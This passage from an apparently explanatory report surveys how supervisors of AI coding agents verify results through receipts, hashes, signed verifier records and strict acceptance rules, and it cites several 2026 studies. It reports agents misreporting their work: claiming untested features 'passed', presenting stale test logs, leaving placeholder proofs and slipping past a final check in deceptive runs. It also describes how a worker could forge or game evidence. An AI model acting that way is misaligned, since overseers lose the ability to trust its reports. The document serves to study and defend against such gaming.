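- risks, open questions, requests to other agents, and recommendations to call an agent back.

Each check in this object has a command or method, an expected result, an actual result, a status of pass, fail or blocked, and a note of whether failure should stop the work. The expected result is a useful addition to Vercel's format because, if the worker records it before running the check, it can't easily pass any result it gets. A worker called back for a repair returns a shorter object with the issues it closed, the files it changed, its evidence and the remaining risk.

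The 13-field format exists only as an instruction in a prompt, so the model may not follow it. The second revision of the instructions lists faults in the previous submission, whose workers presumably already had the format. Its report gave the slowdown as 30-fold when the measurements implied roughly 100-fold, and the agents had created `src/profiler.py` although the task required `src/profile.py`. A short script that checked for the required paths would have caught the wrong file name.

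### A receipt for an answer

Many tasks end in an answer instead of a changed file. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), in which an agent may finish only if each part of its answer follows from recorded data by a permitted calculation. A claim has four parts: the slot (which part of the answer it fills), the value, the evidence and the calculation. Suppose a supervisor asks how much the tax invoiced by a company's Leeds branch rose from February to March:

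| Slot | Value | Evidence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in tax | £310 | Record 17: Leeds, February, £4,120. Record 18: Leeds, March, £4,430 | Difference |

Liu calls the individual records "receipts" and the set of claims a "certificate". The certificate is the part that corresponds to a result receipt. A separate list of requirements, which the agent doesn't write, sets out the slots to fill, the permitted calculations, and the branches and dates that the evidence must cover. An ordinary program then checks that:

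1. the certificate belongs to this task and this set of records;
2. every required slot has a claim, and there are no forbidden extras;
3. each cited record exists and comes from a successful, validated tool call;
4. the records cover the right branch and months;
5. the requirements permit the calculation;
6. repeating the calculation gives the stated value, within a set tolerance.

If any check fails, the agent has to continue, and it receives codes for the reasons. If record 17 described the York branch, the answer would fail the fourth check even if the subtraction was correct.

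Liu tested ECT on 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight planted faults, such as a missing slot or an altered value. ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, while a completion critic based on existing code accepted 252. The critic is a weak baseline because built-in shortcuts decided all of these cases without calling a model. A language model that read the full record accepted only 56 faulty cases, but it also refused 18 of the 36 correct answers, while ECT refused none. The planted faults match ECT's own checks, so its perfect score shows that the checks work as designed but is little evidence of how ECT would handle errors that nobody anticipated. When Liu removed the check that repeats the calculation, ECT accepted all 36 altered values.

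A second experiment let agents continue working after a refusal. In 66 runs that began with an incomplete answer, agents never stopped early without support under ECT, but did so 40 times under a fuller version of the critic. The stricter rule did not prevent agents from finishing. Including runs that began with a complete answer, they reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with ECT and 92 of 132 with the critic.

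ECT shows that an answer follows from the records. If the February figure in the company's database is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, even though the certificate has no errors.

Physical tasks need a different kind of evidence. *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for controlling robots, stores a packet for each action containing the task's identity, the task's state when the action began, observations from before and after the action, and the facts the robot's software proposes to add. The packet may include the software's own "done" signal, but that signal is never sufficient by itself.

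### Measuring what is missing

A supervisor can put a number on how much of the expected evidence has arrived. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, defines receipt completeness as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{expected records that are present}}{\text{all expected records}}$$

Wang's system oversees risky actions, such as publishing company data, and can expect a record at four points: before the agent's input, before a tool call, after the tool call and before the output. Completeness is the share of expected records that arrive. If all four are expected and only the two around the tool call arrive, completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. Unexpected records don't raise it. If no records are expected, completeness is 1 when some are present and 0 when there are none.

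The average across 96 test runs was 0.516. Wang explains that he deliberately included systems that can only import records after the event. He built the system himself and has not released the test cases, so the figure is better read as an illustration of the measure than as an estimate for agent systems in general.

Suppose the supervisor expects the invoice receipt to contain eight records: the starting version, the changed files, database writes, installed libraries, the three checks and the measurement. Six are present, so completeness is 6/8, or 0.75. The poor receipt has none of the records expected of it, so it scores 0.

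The ratio is a convenient warning but a bad basis for accepting work. It gives every record the same weight, so the invoice receipt would still score 0.75 if it had the database and library records but lacked the first two checks, which are the main evidence that the fix works. It also counts false records as much as true ones. A supervisor could raise the score to 1 without gaining any evidence by removing the two missing records from the list of expected ones.

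### How much detail is worth its cost

A receipt uses tokens when the worker writes it and again when the supervisor reads it. The worker uses no tokens on fields that the surrounding program records. A program can also check most of those fields against the definition of done, so the supervising model needs to read only the failures and the open questions.

Liu found that ECT took an average of 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time per run than the fuller critic, adding about a quarter of a US cent to the cost. That seems cheap for avoiding unsupported answers, but the tasks were short and synthetic, and a certificate for a week of programming would be much longer.

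Lee and colleagues report that, after two revisions of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 cost 1.69 times as much as the same model with the task alone. Setting the model to its maximum reasoning effort instead cost 2.19 times as much, and language-model judges preferred the results from the revised instructions. Lee and colleagues attribute the saving to agents passing each other only the information they need, which fits the lower use of stored context that they measured. However, the revisions also changed the agents' instructions and the order of work, so it is unclear how much the 13-field object cost or saved by itself.

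How much detail a receipt needs therefore depends on the task. Nguyen and Tran use three levels of control, from a light one for narrow, well-defined tasks to a deep one for risky or ambiguous tasks. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend closer checking of claims that determine what gets merged or deployed. For a corrected spelling mistake, the changed file and one check are probably enough. The rounding fix changes what customers pay, so it justifies the full receipt, though "42 passed" and a path to the complete log can replace 42 separate results. For a failed test, the supervisor also needs the error message, because "1 failed" could mean that the program computed the wrong tax or that the test file had a typing error.

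## Tying a receipt to the exact work it describes

Suppose that, in the invoice example, the worker runs all 42 tests on version c07be95 and they pass. It then deletes a line in `invoice/tax.py` that looks redundant, saves the result as version e95b0d3, and returns that version with the test log from before the edit. The log is accurate for c07be95, but the deleted line rounded the total, so the new test would fail on e95b0d3. Nobody has run it on that version, which is the one the supervisor receives.

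The supervisor can't see this from the log, because pytest, the program that runs the tests, doesn't print which version of the code it tested. The receipt is stale, meaning that its evidence describes an earlier state of the work. The agent that reported a live service "deployed and healthy" made the same mistake. Changed requirements can also make a receipt stale, as a later section explains.

### How a hash exposes an old log

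A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. For modern methods such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The version codes in the invoice receipt are shortened hashes. Git, the most widely used version control program, computes them from the saved files and their history.

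The surrounding program can therefore record a hash when it runs the tests, and the supervisor can compute the hash again from the files it receives. Here the receipt has c07be95 but the files hash to e95b0d3, so the supervisor knows that the log came from different code without reading the edit or deciding whether it mattered.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, write this rule as a formula. They describe a system of coding agents that works on MewDesign, a commercial design product. With slightly simplified notation, a task may close only if

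$$\forall q \in Q \;\; \exists e: \quad e.\text{claim} = q \;\wedge\; e.\text{version} = H \;\wedge\; e.\text{result} = \text{pass}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of claims that need evidence, $e$ is a piece of evidence and $H$ is the current version. Every claim in $Q$ needs a passing result for the current version. The old test log meets the first and last conditions but not the one about the version.

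Once at MewDesign, a new version arrived after a person had approved the previous one and its automated tests had passed. The system treated the approval as void and refused to reuse the test results. Pang and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is feasible but don't claim that it reduces errors. Their audit covers 26 work items at one company, and only five proposed changes reached a test approval tied to a version. Three of those went on to a test release, and two stopped before the merge.

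The version can change after the system checks it but before the system acts. A supervisor can reduce this risk by merging the exact version it checked, identified by its hash, instead of the newest one.

Editing a comment changes the hash, just as breaking a formula does. Rerunning 42 quick tests after such an edit is little trouble, but it could also mean repeating a day of measurements on a trained model. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes limiting revalidation to individual claims, so that evidence a change doesn't affect could remain valid. But someone then has to decide what the change affects, and the worker that deleted the "redundant" line got that kind of decision wrong.

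### What the hash should cover

A Git commit hash covers only committed changes. If the worker edits a file and runs the tests before committing, the hash on the receipt identifies a version that the tests never ran on. The surrounding program should hash the files on disk when the tests start.

The hash should cover the text of the command and any scripts and settings that decide what the check does. `pytest` and `pytest -k total` can both end in a pass, but the second runs only some of the tests. The text alone isn't always enough. The third check in the invoice receipt runs a script, `tools/compare_tests.py`, which a worker could change without changing the command.

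If a program joins several files together before hashing them, different sets of files can produce the same hash. For example, files containing "ab" and "c" give the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc". Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, avoids this by hashing each file separately, listing the names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashing the list. Renaming a file therefore also changes the final hash.

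**The environment.** The same code can behave differently with other libraries or on another machine. Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, describes a set of tests that gave 9 failures and 10 errors in a restricted sandbox, a closed-off space for running code, and 7 failures and 12 errors in a different sandbox. The code from before the change also gave 7 and 12. These matching counts don't establish that the change broke nothing, because the report omitted the environment of the earlier run and the names of the failing tests. It also omitted whether libraries or settings differed between the two sandboxes, and Hua concludes that the cause is undetermined. An environment hash would have shown which runs were comparable, but finding out what differed would also require the underlying list of libraries and settings.

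A hash can't cover some things, such as a live database or another company's tax-rate service. An expiry time on the receipt limits how long they have had to change. Hua's receipts last for at most an hour, with a 30-second allowance for clocks that disagree. Farley suggests a default of 24 hours for receipts offered as proof of a current permission. He advises no limit for an auditor reading old records, since the auditor would otherwise have to reject nearly everything.

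### Three strengths of evidence

A hash catches honest mix-ups but does little against a dishonest worker. Anyone who has the files can compute their hash, so the worker could write "42 passed" beside e95b0d3 without running any tests. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. Under its acceptance rule, each piece of required evidence must be valid, fresh and authentic, and failing any one of these is enough for refusal.

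Digital signatures let people and programs check that a receipt is authentic. The verifier (the program, model or person that tests the result) uses a secret key to compute a signature from the receipt's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those contents. If someone later changes "41 passed" to "42 passed", the check fails.

| Evidence | What it proves | Whom the supervisor must trust |
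|---|---|---|
| A log that the worker could have written | Only that the worker returned this text | The worker |
| A record bound by hash to a stated version | Which files, command and environment the record is about, and whether they match the result | Whoever wrote the record, unless the supervisor reruns the command |
| A record signed by a verifier whose key the worker cannot reach | That the verifier issued this record for this version, and that nobody has changed it since | The verifier, the machine it runs on and whoever controls the key |

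A supervisor that doesn't trust the worker still has to rerun the check behind a hash-bound record, unless a verifier it trusts has signed the record. But a signature without a hash doesn't prevent the mistake in the invoice example, because a verifier could honestly sign "42 passed" and the worker could still attach that record to the wrong code.

The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. *RAILS* (2026), a design for trade between AI agents, sorts evidence into six classes, with an agent's unsigned claims ranked lowest. An agent's own signature links a claim to the agent's key, but no independent observer has confirmed the claim. A signed build receipt from an outside testing service is in a different class because the service has no stake in the result.

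Farley requires the supervisor to obtain the public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise a forger could create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt and enclose the public key, and the signature would check out. Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. If a receipt contains evidence attributed to another party, Farley counts it as independent only if that party signed it and the reader has separate grounds for believing that the receipt's signer doesn't control that party's key.

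Bernstein's *audit receipt*, a page of a software project's documentation, describes receipts that include the public key so that they are self-contained. Auditors "may" also obtain the key separately for additional trust, whereas Farley's rules would require them to.

### Hua's signed receipts

Hua has built and tested a receipt of the strongest kind in the table. It is part of a system that Hua runs alone, in which coding agents work on six software projects, mainly for healthcare and elderly care. The receipt is meant to guard against an agent that tries to get its work accepted without meeting the checks, or one that somebody has manipulated through text in its input. Such an agent might edit the tests, forge a pass or present results from different code.

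The checks run on a separate machine, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent's files and credentials don't include the signing key. When the checks finish, the verifier signs a receipt with five pieces of identifying information:

- the repository, meaning the store that holds the project's code;
- an identifier for the task;
- the version from which the work started;
- a hash of the files as they stood at the check;
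- a hash of the environment.

The verifier computes both hashes itself, so the agent can't supply convenient ones. Hua then tried to get altered or misused receipts accepted:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered contents, or the wrong signing key | Rejected, invalid signature |
| Expired receipt | Rejected |
| Different task, starting version or environment | Rejected, receipt does not belong to this work |
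| Code changed after signing | Rejected, stale |
| No change | Accepted |

In the invoice failure, the code changed after signing. Six further runs on a real server tested the whole process. The verifier rejected a receipt that had a placeholder instead of the environment hash. It also failed a deliberately broken change and passed the same change after a repair. Some problems were more mundane, such as a missing program that stopped the verifier from fetching the code.

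These tests support Hua's claim that the rejection rules work in the cases tried. Hua doesn't claim more than that, and the paper has no data on whether receipts reduce the number of wrong results that supervising agents accept. The records also don't include how often Hua repeated each test, or whether Hua changed the task, starting version and environment one at a time.

The separation between worker and verifier is also weaker than it appears from the design. The program that runs the checks and the program that publishes accepted work share a virtual machine and a user account, and the scheduler holds an administrator's credentials. Anyone who took over that machine or the scheduler could bypass the verifier. Hua excludes such attacks from the threat model, and no test had an agent try to reach the verifier.

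Hua raises two further questions that the design documents don't answer. First, none of the listed fields identifies the set of checks. If the supervisor adds a check for credit notes at noon, a receipt from 11:30 might still be accepted because the code and environment are the same. Second, to check the invoice fix, the verifier has to run code and tests that the worker wrote, and those could try to read the signing key. The documents don't describe how Hua's system keeps the key separate from that code. This may matter more than the strength of the signature, since anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

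### What alteration tests can show

Hua credits an earlier system, described in *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), with a very similar mechanism. The system lets a coding task move to a state such as "tested" or "done" only on fresh evidence tied to the current source code. According to Hua, its receipts also include hashes of the policy and the set of commands, which would cover the credit-note case. In Huang and colleagues' own test, the system rejected 18 classes of alteration and accepted no altered receipt. The next section covers their separate experiment on control loops.

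Huang and colleagues use "proof" to mean evidence that meets the system's rules under stated assumptions about trust, and they say it doesn't mean the program is correct. According to Hua, those assumptions include a signing key kept on the same machine and a test runner that nobody has compromised. Outsiders could not easily repeat the test at first, because the Proof-or-Stop project page still listed the code as coming soon in August 2026.

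*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) reports a third self-run test with a perfect result. The test applied 16 classes of alteration to signed records of messages between agents. The verifier gave the expected answer in all 2,000 calls, 400 of which used unaltered records.

Perfect scores are less impressive here than for a language model. A standard signature method will reject an altered record every time if the programmer has used it properly, so the tests mostly detect programming mistakes. The more worrying failure is an alteration the designers didn't think of, or a fact they left out of the signed record. Hua's tests include no case in which the set of checks changes, so their perfect result doesn't show whether such a change would be caught. A more informative test would ask an outside team, or a capable agent, to get bad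 work accepted by any means.

### Software supply chains and the IETF drafts

Software developers faced much of this problem before they had AI workers. A program passes through many steps between its source code and a customer's computer, and someone could replace a file between any two of them. Hua traces signed receipts to two responses to this problem. In-toto, presented in 2019, uses cryptography to verify each step in the chain. SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, reached version 1.0 in 2023. It requires that build steps written by a project's developers have no access to the signing keys.

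The SLSA rule applies closely to agents because a verifier runs tests that a worker wrote, just as a build step runs code that the build service didn't write. In both cases, the code being judged must not be able to sign its own approval. Hua concedes that the shared machine and user account keep the system from meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. Bernstein can export a receipt as an in-toto statement, which existing in-toto and SLSA tools can check.

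Several people are now trying to standardise receipts for AI agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months at most unless someone updates it. The proposals below are individual drafts, and none is an IETF standard:

- Farley's draft records whether an agent was allowed to use a tool, and under which policy. The August 2026 revision expires on 2 March 2027. Farley submitted it independently and for information only.
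- Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes one signed record for each action an agent takes. This draft is meant to become a standard and expires on 16 February 2027.
- *Correctover Conformance Shape (CCS)* (2026) defines a receipt for each decision to permit, refuse or escalate a tool call, with hashes of the request, the response and the configuration. A related draft, *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026), offers these receipts as evidence for a proposed auditing system for agents. Both date from August 2026.

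Toraman's draft builds on SCITT, a general architecture for signed statements about supply chains, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its main addition is a log run by a separate service. When the service registers a receipt, it signs a confirmation, which the issuer can't produce alone. Toraman notes that someone still has to monitor the log, because its operator could show different versions to different people. Toraman also says the existing software doesn't yet produce everything registration requires.

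Building on the details of any of these formats would be risky. The April 2026 version of Farley's draft required issuers to hash a receipt's contents and sign the hash. The August revision requires issuers to sign the contents directly, without hashing them first. A program that follows one revision will reject a correctly signed receipt made under the other.

The drafts also have a narrower scope than a result receipt. They cover single actions and permissions, such as whether the worker could run `pytest`, but not whether the invoice fix meets its definition of done. A supervisor could include these records as evidence in a result receipt, but would still need its own rules for which checks a task requires.

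### What authenticity leaves open

Toraman stresses that a correctly signed receipt can still record an agent's mistake, be based on false inputs or describe an action that did not have the intended effect.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on evidence from tests of AI agents, distinguishes several questions that a valid signature leaves open. One is whether the record contains enough to recompute the result. A record that says only "Tax: 4 cents" doesn't, but one that lists the amounts on each line of the sample invoice does. Another is whether any records are missing. Suppose one of the 42 tests is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A worker could ask for five signed runs and hand over the only one that passed, with a genuine signature. To reveal such gaps, *ClaimReceipt* compares the records with a list of expected runs that was signed beforehand.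 The supervisor could also detect missing runs by having the verifier number them.

Even a complete set of genuine records can't compensate for a poor test. Suppose the worker's new test uses an invoice on which every line has the same tax rate. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as the definition of done requires, and the verifier signs both results for the right version. If the new code still rounds wrongly when an invoice mixes two tax rates, then even though every field in the receipt is authentic, customers will get wrong bills.

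## How a supervisor decides whether to accept a result

In the invoice example, the supervisor now has the full receipt, the changed files and its own four-condition definition of done. It can start with the quickest checks and leave the slowest until last. Checking the code version before running the 42 tests also avoids testing the wrong version.

### From receipt to verdict

A program first checks the receipt against the schema. If a required field is missing or has an impossible value, the supervisor can return the receipt without opening the files. Because the supervisor has not yet examined the fix, it should ask for a corrected receipt rather than new work.

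The program then checks that the task, attempt and version match. The receipt has to be for attempt 1 of invoice-rounding, and the files that arrived have to hash to c07be95. Mix-ups are easy when several agents work at once. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewing agent that comments on a patch with the right filename after a retry has created a second task and the source code has changed. The conversation can look coherent even though no record shows that the reviewer saw the files the worker delivered.

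Next, the program looks for missing evidence by going through the conditions one at a time:

| Condition | Evidence in the receipt |
|---|---|
| Round once, on the total | New test passes (check 2), and the sample invoice comes to 4 cents |
| New test fails on the old code and passes on the new | Checks 1 and 2 |
| Existing tests remain and pass | Checks 2 and 3 |
| No changes outside the invoice module | List of changed files |

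Without check 1, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the new test passes no matter what the code does. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on agents that work in repeated cycles, distinguishes two negative results of a check, "your artifact is wrong" and "I cannot tell". The supervisor should withhold acceptance in both cases, but in the first the worker has to repair the code, and in the second someone only has to run the check. A system fails closed if it withholds acceptance whenever required evidence is missing or unclear.

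A refusal is more useful if it identifies what is missing. In the engineering system that *Nidus* (2026) describes, a delivery without evidence of formal verification gets a message identifying the step it still has to pass.

Evidence can also conflict. If one record shows the new test passing on c07be95 and another shows it failing, a program that looks only for a passing record will miss the conflict. In Christopher Koch's design in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a single failure or error among the records for a claim leaves the claim unsupported. Koch also limits what each source can establish, so a unit test can support a claim about the code but not a claim that a person approved the change.

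The supervisor then compares the declared changes with the actual ones. Git can list every file that differs between 8f31c2a and c07be95, and the list should match the three paths in the receipt. The supervisor also needs to read the test files, because check 3 compared only test names, and a worker could keep all 41 old names while weakening one of the tests. The receipt has no record of database writes or installed libraries. None of the four conditions covers these, so the gap doesn't block acceptance here, but the supervisor can easily check whether the worker had access to a database.

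Next, the supervisor should rerun the commands from its own definition of done, using its own copy of `tools/compare_tests.py` because the worker could have changed the script. If it runs the tests on a clean machine with only the project's declared libraries installed, it also finds out whether the fix depends on something the worker installed and didn't mention.

No program can settle some questions, such as whether the rounding belongs in `invoice/tax.py` or in a shared function that credit notes also use. *the tests passed the patch still guessed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark built around this kind of choice. In one version of its task, neither the request nor the code shows whether a rule belongs in one component or in a shared one. Both changes can pass every available test, but the shared change might alter how a warehouse behaves, and the local one might duplicate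 an existing rule. The benchmark therefore requires the agent to ask one question and stop before changing any production code.

A person or a model has to judge such questions by reading the change. According to Huang and colleagues, independent review raised 93% of one set of findings in their own project while the author's tests were passing. A review's value depends partly on who does it. Koch's grades of independence start with the worker checking itself, move through a fresh context and a separate role to a reviewer who has no power to change the work or the criteria, and end with a separate person, team or organisation. He warns that a second call to a model doesn't reach the last two grades just because it uses another prompt or model.

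### What the supervisor should record

The last step is to record a verdict. Koch calls the supervisor's own record a gate receipt. The worker's receipt offers evidence, and the gate receipt explains what the supervisor made of it. A gate receipt for the invoice fix, with some of his fields left out, could look like this:

```
task                  invoice-rounding, attempt 1
result version        c07be95
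definition of done    version 1
judged by             acceptance program
                      reviewing agent, fresh context

round on the total    met   all tests rerun; reviewer read tax.py
new test              met   failed on 8f31c2a, passed on c07be95
existing tests        met   41 kept unedited, all passed
invoice module only   met   3 changed files, all in invoice/

rejected evidence     none
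exceptions            none
passed to a person    Should invoices already sent be corrected?
verdict               accepted, for merging c07be95 only
```

The worker's open question doesn't prevent acceptance, because the definition of done covers only how the program rounds from now on. But the supervisor shouldn't drop the question, since customers may have paid the wrong tax.

If the worker had delivered e95b0d3, the version with the deleted line, the verdict would be "refused" and the reason would be that the test results belong to c07be95. Without that reason, the worker would have to guess what was wrong. Nguyen and Tran had this problem in their own records, where seven refusals from production use have only the generic reason "verify_blocked", so nobody can now determine what went wrong.

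Koch adds rules for before and after the verdict. The worker must not be able to change the definition of done, and nobody may relax it while a check is going badly. If a person with the authority to do so waives an unmet condition, the supervisor records it as "waived", not as a pass. Immediately before the merge, the system checks again that the version, the rules and the approval still match the gate receipt. So far this is a design with reference software, whose tests show that a program can apply the rules. Koch has no data from real projects on whether gate receipts reduce errors or how much they slow the work down.

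### Why one unmet condition is enough

Nguyen and Tran state their acceptance rule as a conjunction, a set of conditions joined by "and":

$$\text{Accept} = \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{11}$$

The verifier reads each condition from stored records, not from the conversation. In plain words, the eleven are:

- **The task (two conditions).** The recorded objective and success criteria match the current ones, and the system has refreshed any outdated information or ruled it out.
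- **The claim and its evidence (three).** A structured claim exists and reports the work as done, not as partial or not fixed. Verification ran in the required mode. The evidence reaches the required minimum.
- **Responsibility (two).** The records show who owns the task and who is accountable for it, and no veto is in force.
- **Unfinished business (four).** No reason for blocking the task remains unresolved. Somebody has dealt with any serious warning or dismissed it under the rules. No repair is in progress. If a difficult task required escalation, a diagnostic reviewer saw it before the escalation board did.

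The system accepts a claim only if all eleven conditions hold. Each condition guards against a different fault, so meeting ten doesn't make up for failing the other. A points system would give a claim 10 out of 11, or 91%, even if the unmet condition were the one about evidence. But a clear owner and an up-to-date objective don't make it any more likely that the 42 tests passed.

The verifier may not repair the work for the same reason. If it quietly fixed a failing patch and recorded a success, the record would not show whether the verifier had only checked the patch or also repaired it, and nobody independent would have checked the repaired version.

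When a result must meet every condition, each added condition is one more chance to refuse correct work. If each of the eleven conditions wrongly rejects 2% of correct results, independently of the others, only $0.98^{11}$, or about 80%, of correct results are accepted on the first attempt.

Nguyen and Tran's evidence doesn't show how large this problem is in their system, because the verifier withheld acceptance only nine times, one of them in a drill. They also ran a separate advisory checker that audits many of the same conditions. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as blocked or risky, but by their count only two of those warnings were right, so it makes sense that they don't let it block anything.

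Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, takes the strict approach further and proves a "No-False-Success" theorem. In Deng's system, an agent can't end with a claim of "done" unless the check for that claim ran and passed. The proof assumes that the checks are sound, so it covers a worker that never ran the tests, but not one whose tests are too weak to catch the error.

### Does checking receipts change the outcome?

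Jesus Salas's paper *Correct Is Not Governed* describes MATRIX, a program he built around language models that keeps a permanent log of tasks, receipts and verdicts. The models interpret documents, make plans and do the work. MATRIX issues a task only when the task's preconditions hold, compares each receipt with the task's definition of done, and closes the task only if they match. When a retry succeeds, the failed receipt stays in the log.

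Study 2 in the paper concerns taking on a new vendor. Both arms used the same small model, Phi-4, and the same plan with six obligations, which the model had already reviewed against a general checklist. The direct arm then carried out the plan and accepted its own claims of completion, while the other arm had to satisfy MATRIX. In both arms, the claim for one obligation lacked the evidence that its definition of done required.

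In the first test, the direct arm closed the task on an unsupported claim in all 3 runs, while MATRIX kept the task open in all 3. The second test allowed one retry. MATRIX told the model which evidence was missing, checked the countersigned replacement and closed the task in all 3 runs. The direct arm again closed the task on the unsupported claim every time.

Salas wrote both cases himself, and each was run three times. Three identical outcomes show that the behaviour was stable on that case, but not that it would recur on other tasks. Salas also deliberately left out the evidence and wrote the rule that detects the omission, so MATRIX was bound to catch it if the software worked.

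The comparison also favors MATRIX more than it first appears to, because the model in the direct arm reviewed its plan before the work but nobody asked it to review the evidence afterwards. A second model with the same evidence and the same definition of done might also have caught the gap, and Salas proposes that comparison for future work. Study 2 does show that a good plan isn't a substitute for checking the result, because the plan was complete in every run and the model in the direct arm still closed the task without the evidence.

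Salas found a more worrying fault in a later test that used a different route to closure. MATRIX closed two of three deceptive runs because a model's revised answer bypassed the final check. The program now recalculates the verdict from the individual checks and rejects any proposed verdict that contradicts them. Other supervisors should do the same, because a model's verdict of "accepted" needs checking just as the worker's claim does.

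Huang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Proof-or-Stop, their system for coding tasks. They wanted to know how often a loop of agents ends with work that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, and they compared three kinds of loop on 1,800 cases each, all seeded with a fault:

| Loop | Wrong work that passed the visible tests |
|---|---|
| Plain loop with a matched computing budget | 31 (1.7%) |
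| Loop with a reviewer who could only advise | 14 (0.8%) |
| Loop in which review had to pass before the work could advance | 2 (0.1%) |

The comparison between the plain and the gated loop was preregistered. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14 against 2 result is more interesting for a supervisor. The advisory reviewer used nearly as many tokens as the gated one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the power to block, presumably because agents sometimes ignore a review when they are allowed to.

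The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute ones, since even the plain loop rarely ended this way. The 1,800 cases come from only 24 tasks and one family of models, so they are less informative than 1,800 separate tasks would be. The outcome measure also doesn't count failures to deliver, so a loop that never delivered anything would score a perfect zero.

### What strict acceptance can cost

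*LoopSkill*, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, lets a task advance only if the records for the task, version, report, review and several other items all match. They tested it on 20 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, with 30 minutes for each task, including time spent on procedure. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. An agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of the 19 tasks with a valid score, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19.

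None of those 19 LoopSkill runs completed the acceptance procedure, so even the seven correct patches did not receive final acceptance.

This evidence is weak too. On the 18 tasks where both LoopSkill and the reviewed agent had a score, their results differed on only four, all solved only by the reviewed agent (exact test, p = 0.125). Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after interim results were visible, and they call it exploratory. They have no estimate of how often LoopSkill accepts wrong work, so the study can't show what LoopSkill gained in exchange for the lost patches. A longer time limit might have helped, but they didn't test one.

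They blame the amount of paperwork the language model had to do, and recommend moving it into ordinary software and leaving the model to write the code. This fits the case for letting the surrounding program fill in most of a receipt. A worker that has to copy a dozen identifiers into the right fields will sometimes get one wrong, and a strict supervisor will then refuse good work because of a clerical error.

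### A checker that the worker can use but not influence

Strict checks waste less work if the worker can find out before submitting whether its result will pass. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system that allows this. Trellis turns mathematical proofs written for people into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In early experiments with simpler systems, agents sometimes reported a finished proof that still contained the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing argument.

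Trellis builds and checks proofs on a separate server. The worker can send its edits there while it works and read the results. When the worker submits, the supervising program calls the same server, and only that result counts toward acceptance. In both cases the server copies the worker's files into the supervisor's own workspace and builds them there. The worker can't change that workspace, so it can't pass by altering its own environment. The checks are identical, so good work also won't be rejected because of a difference between the two environments.

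When a worker submits an edit, Trellis first checks that the files have the right form and that the worker changed only what it was allowed to change. It then rebuilds the proof from scratch and looks for placeholders and unapproved assumptions. Other agents review the edit only after these checks, judging what a program can't, such as whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. The system saves accepted edits as checkpoints and rolls back rejected ones.

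Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. In one early experiment, a single wrong definition deep in the files changed the meaning of every theorem the system was supposed to prove. A person therefore approves the key statements before the proving starts, and any later change to them requires a new approval. In a run on a recent paper about Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, the key statements were five theorems and four definitions out of 156 items. The run took roughly two days, and all 119 of its proofs passed the checker.

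Pegden has no matched comparison with and without the shared checker, so the successful run can't show how much the checker contributed. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a Lean proof that passes establishes its statement, whereas passing 42 tests establishes much less about an invoice program. The invoice program's supervisor could still copy the arrangement by running the tests on its own server and letting the worker call that server. The worker would still have some influence because it writes the new test, but the supervisor could remove that influence by writing the test itself before assigning the task.

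### Rerunning checks or trusting the logs

In the invoice example, a supervisor that reruns every check has almost no need for the test results in the receipt. It can take the commands from its own definition of done, rerun the 42 tests in seconds, and replace the old result with the new one.

The rest of the receipt is harder to replace. A supervisor can't learn from a rerun why the worker changed `invoice/pdf.py`, that the worker had no access to real invoices, or that there is a question about invoices already sent. Some checks can't be repeated, such as an observation of a live service at the moment of an update, and others would do harm if repeated, such as a test that sends a real payment. A receipt also lets the supervisor reject a result for the wrong version before rerunning any checks. If the supervisor does rerun a check, it needs the receipt to notice that the answer has changed,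 which means that the test is flaky, the environments differ or the record is false.

Trusting the logs instead is risky if the worker can write them. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), a paper on how surrounding software should constrain agents, separates hard evidence, which doesn't depend on trusting the agent, from soft evidence, such as the agent's own account of its work. Its examples of hard evidence include test reruns, commit hashes and comparisons of database snapshots. While *Nidus* was in development, an agent submitted a record with the status "passed", and an audit named as the witness, for features it had never tested. A log from the surrounding program is much better evidence than a record the agent wrote, though it can also mislead, as *Hearsay* found.

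Between these two policies, the supervisor can rerun a sample of the checks:

| | Rerun everything | Rerun a sample | Trust the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Every check a second time | A chosen share of that | Reading the logs |
| What can get through | Errors that the checks don't test for | Also false results outside the sample | Also any false or incomplete log |
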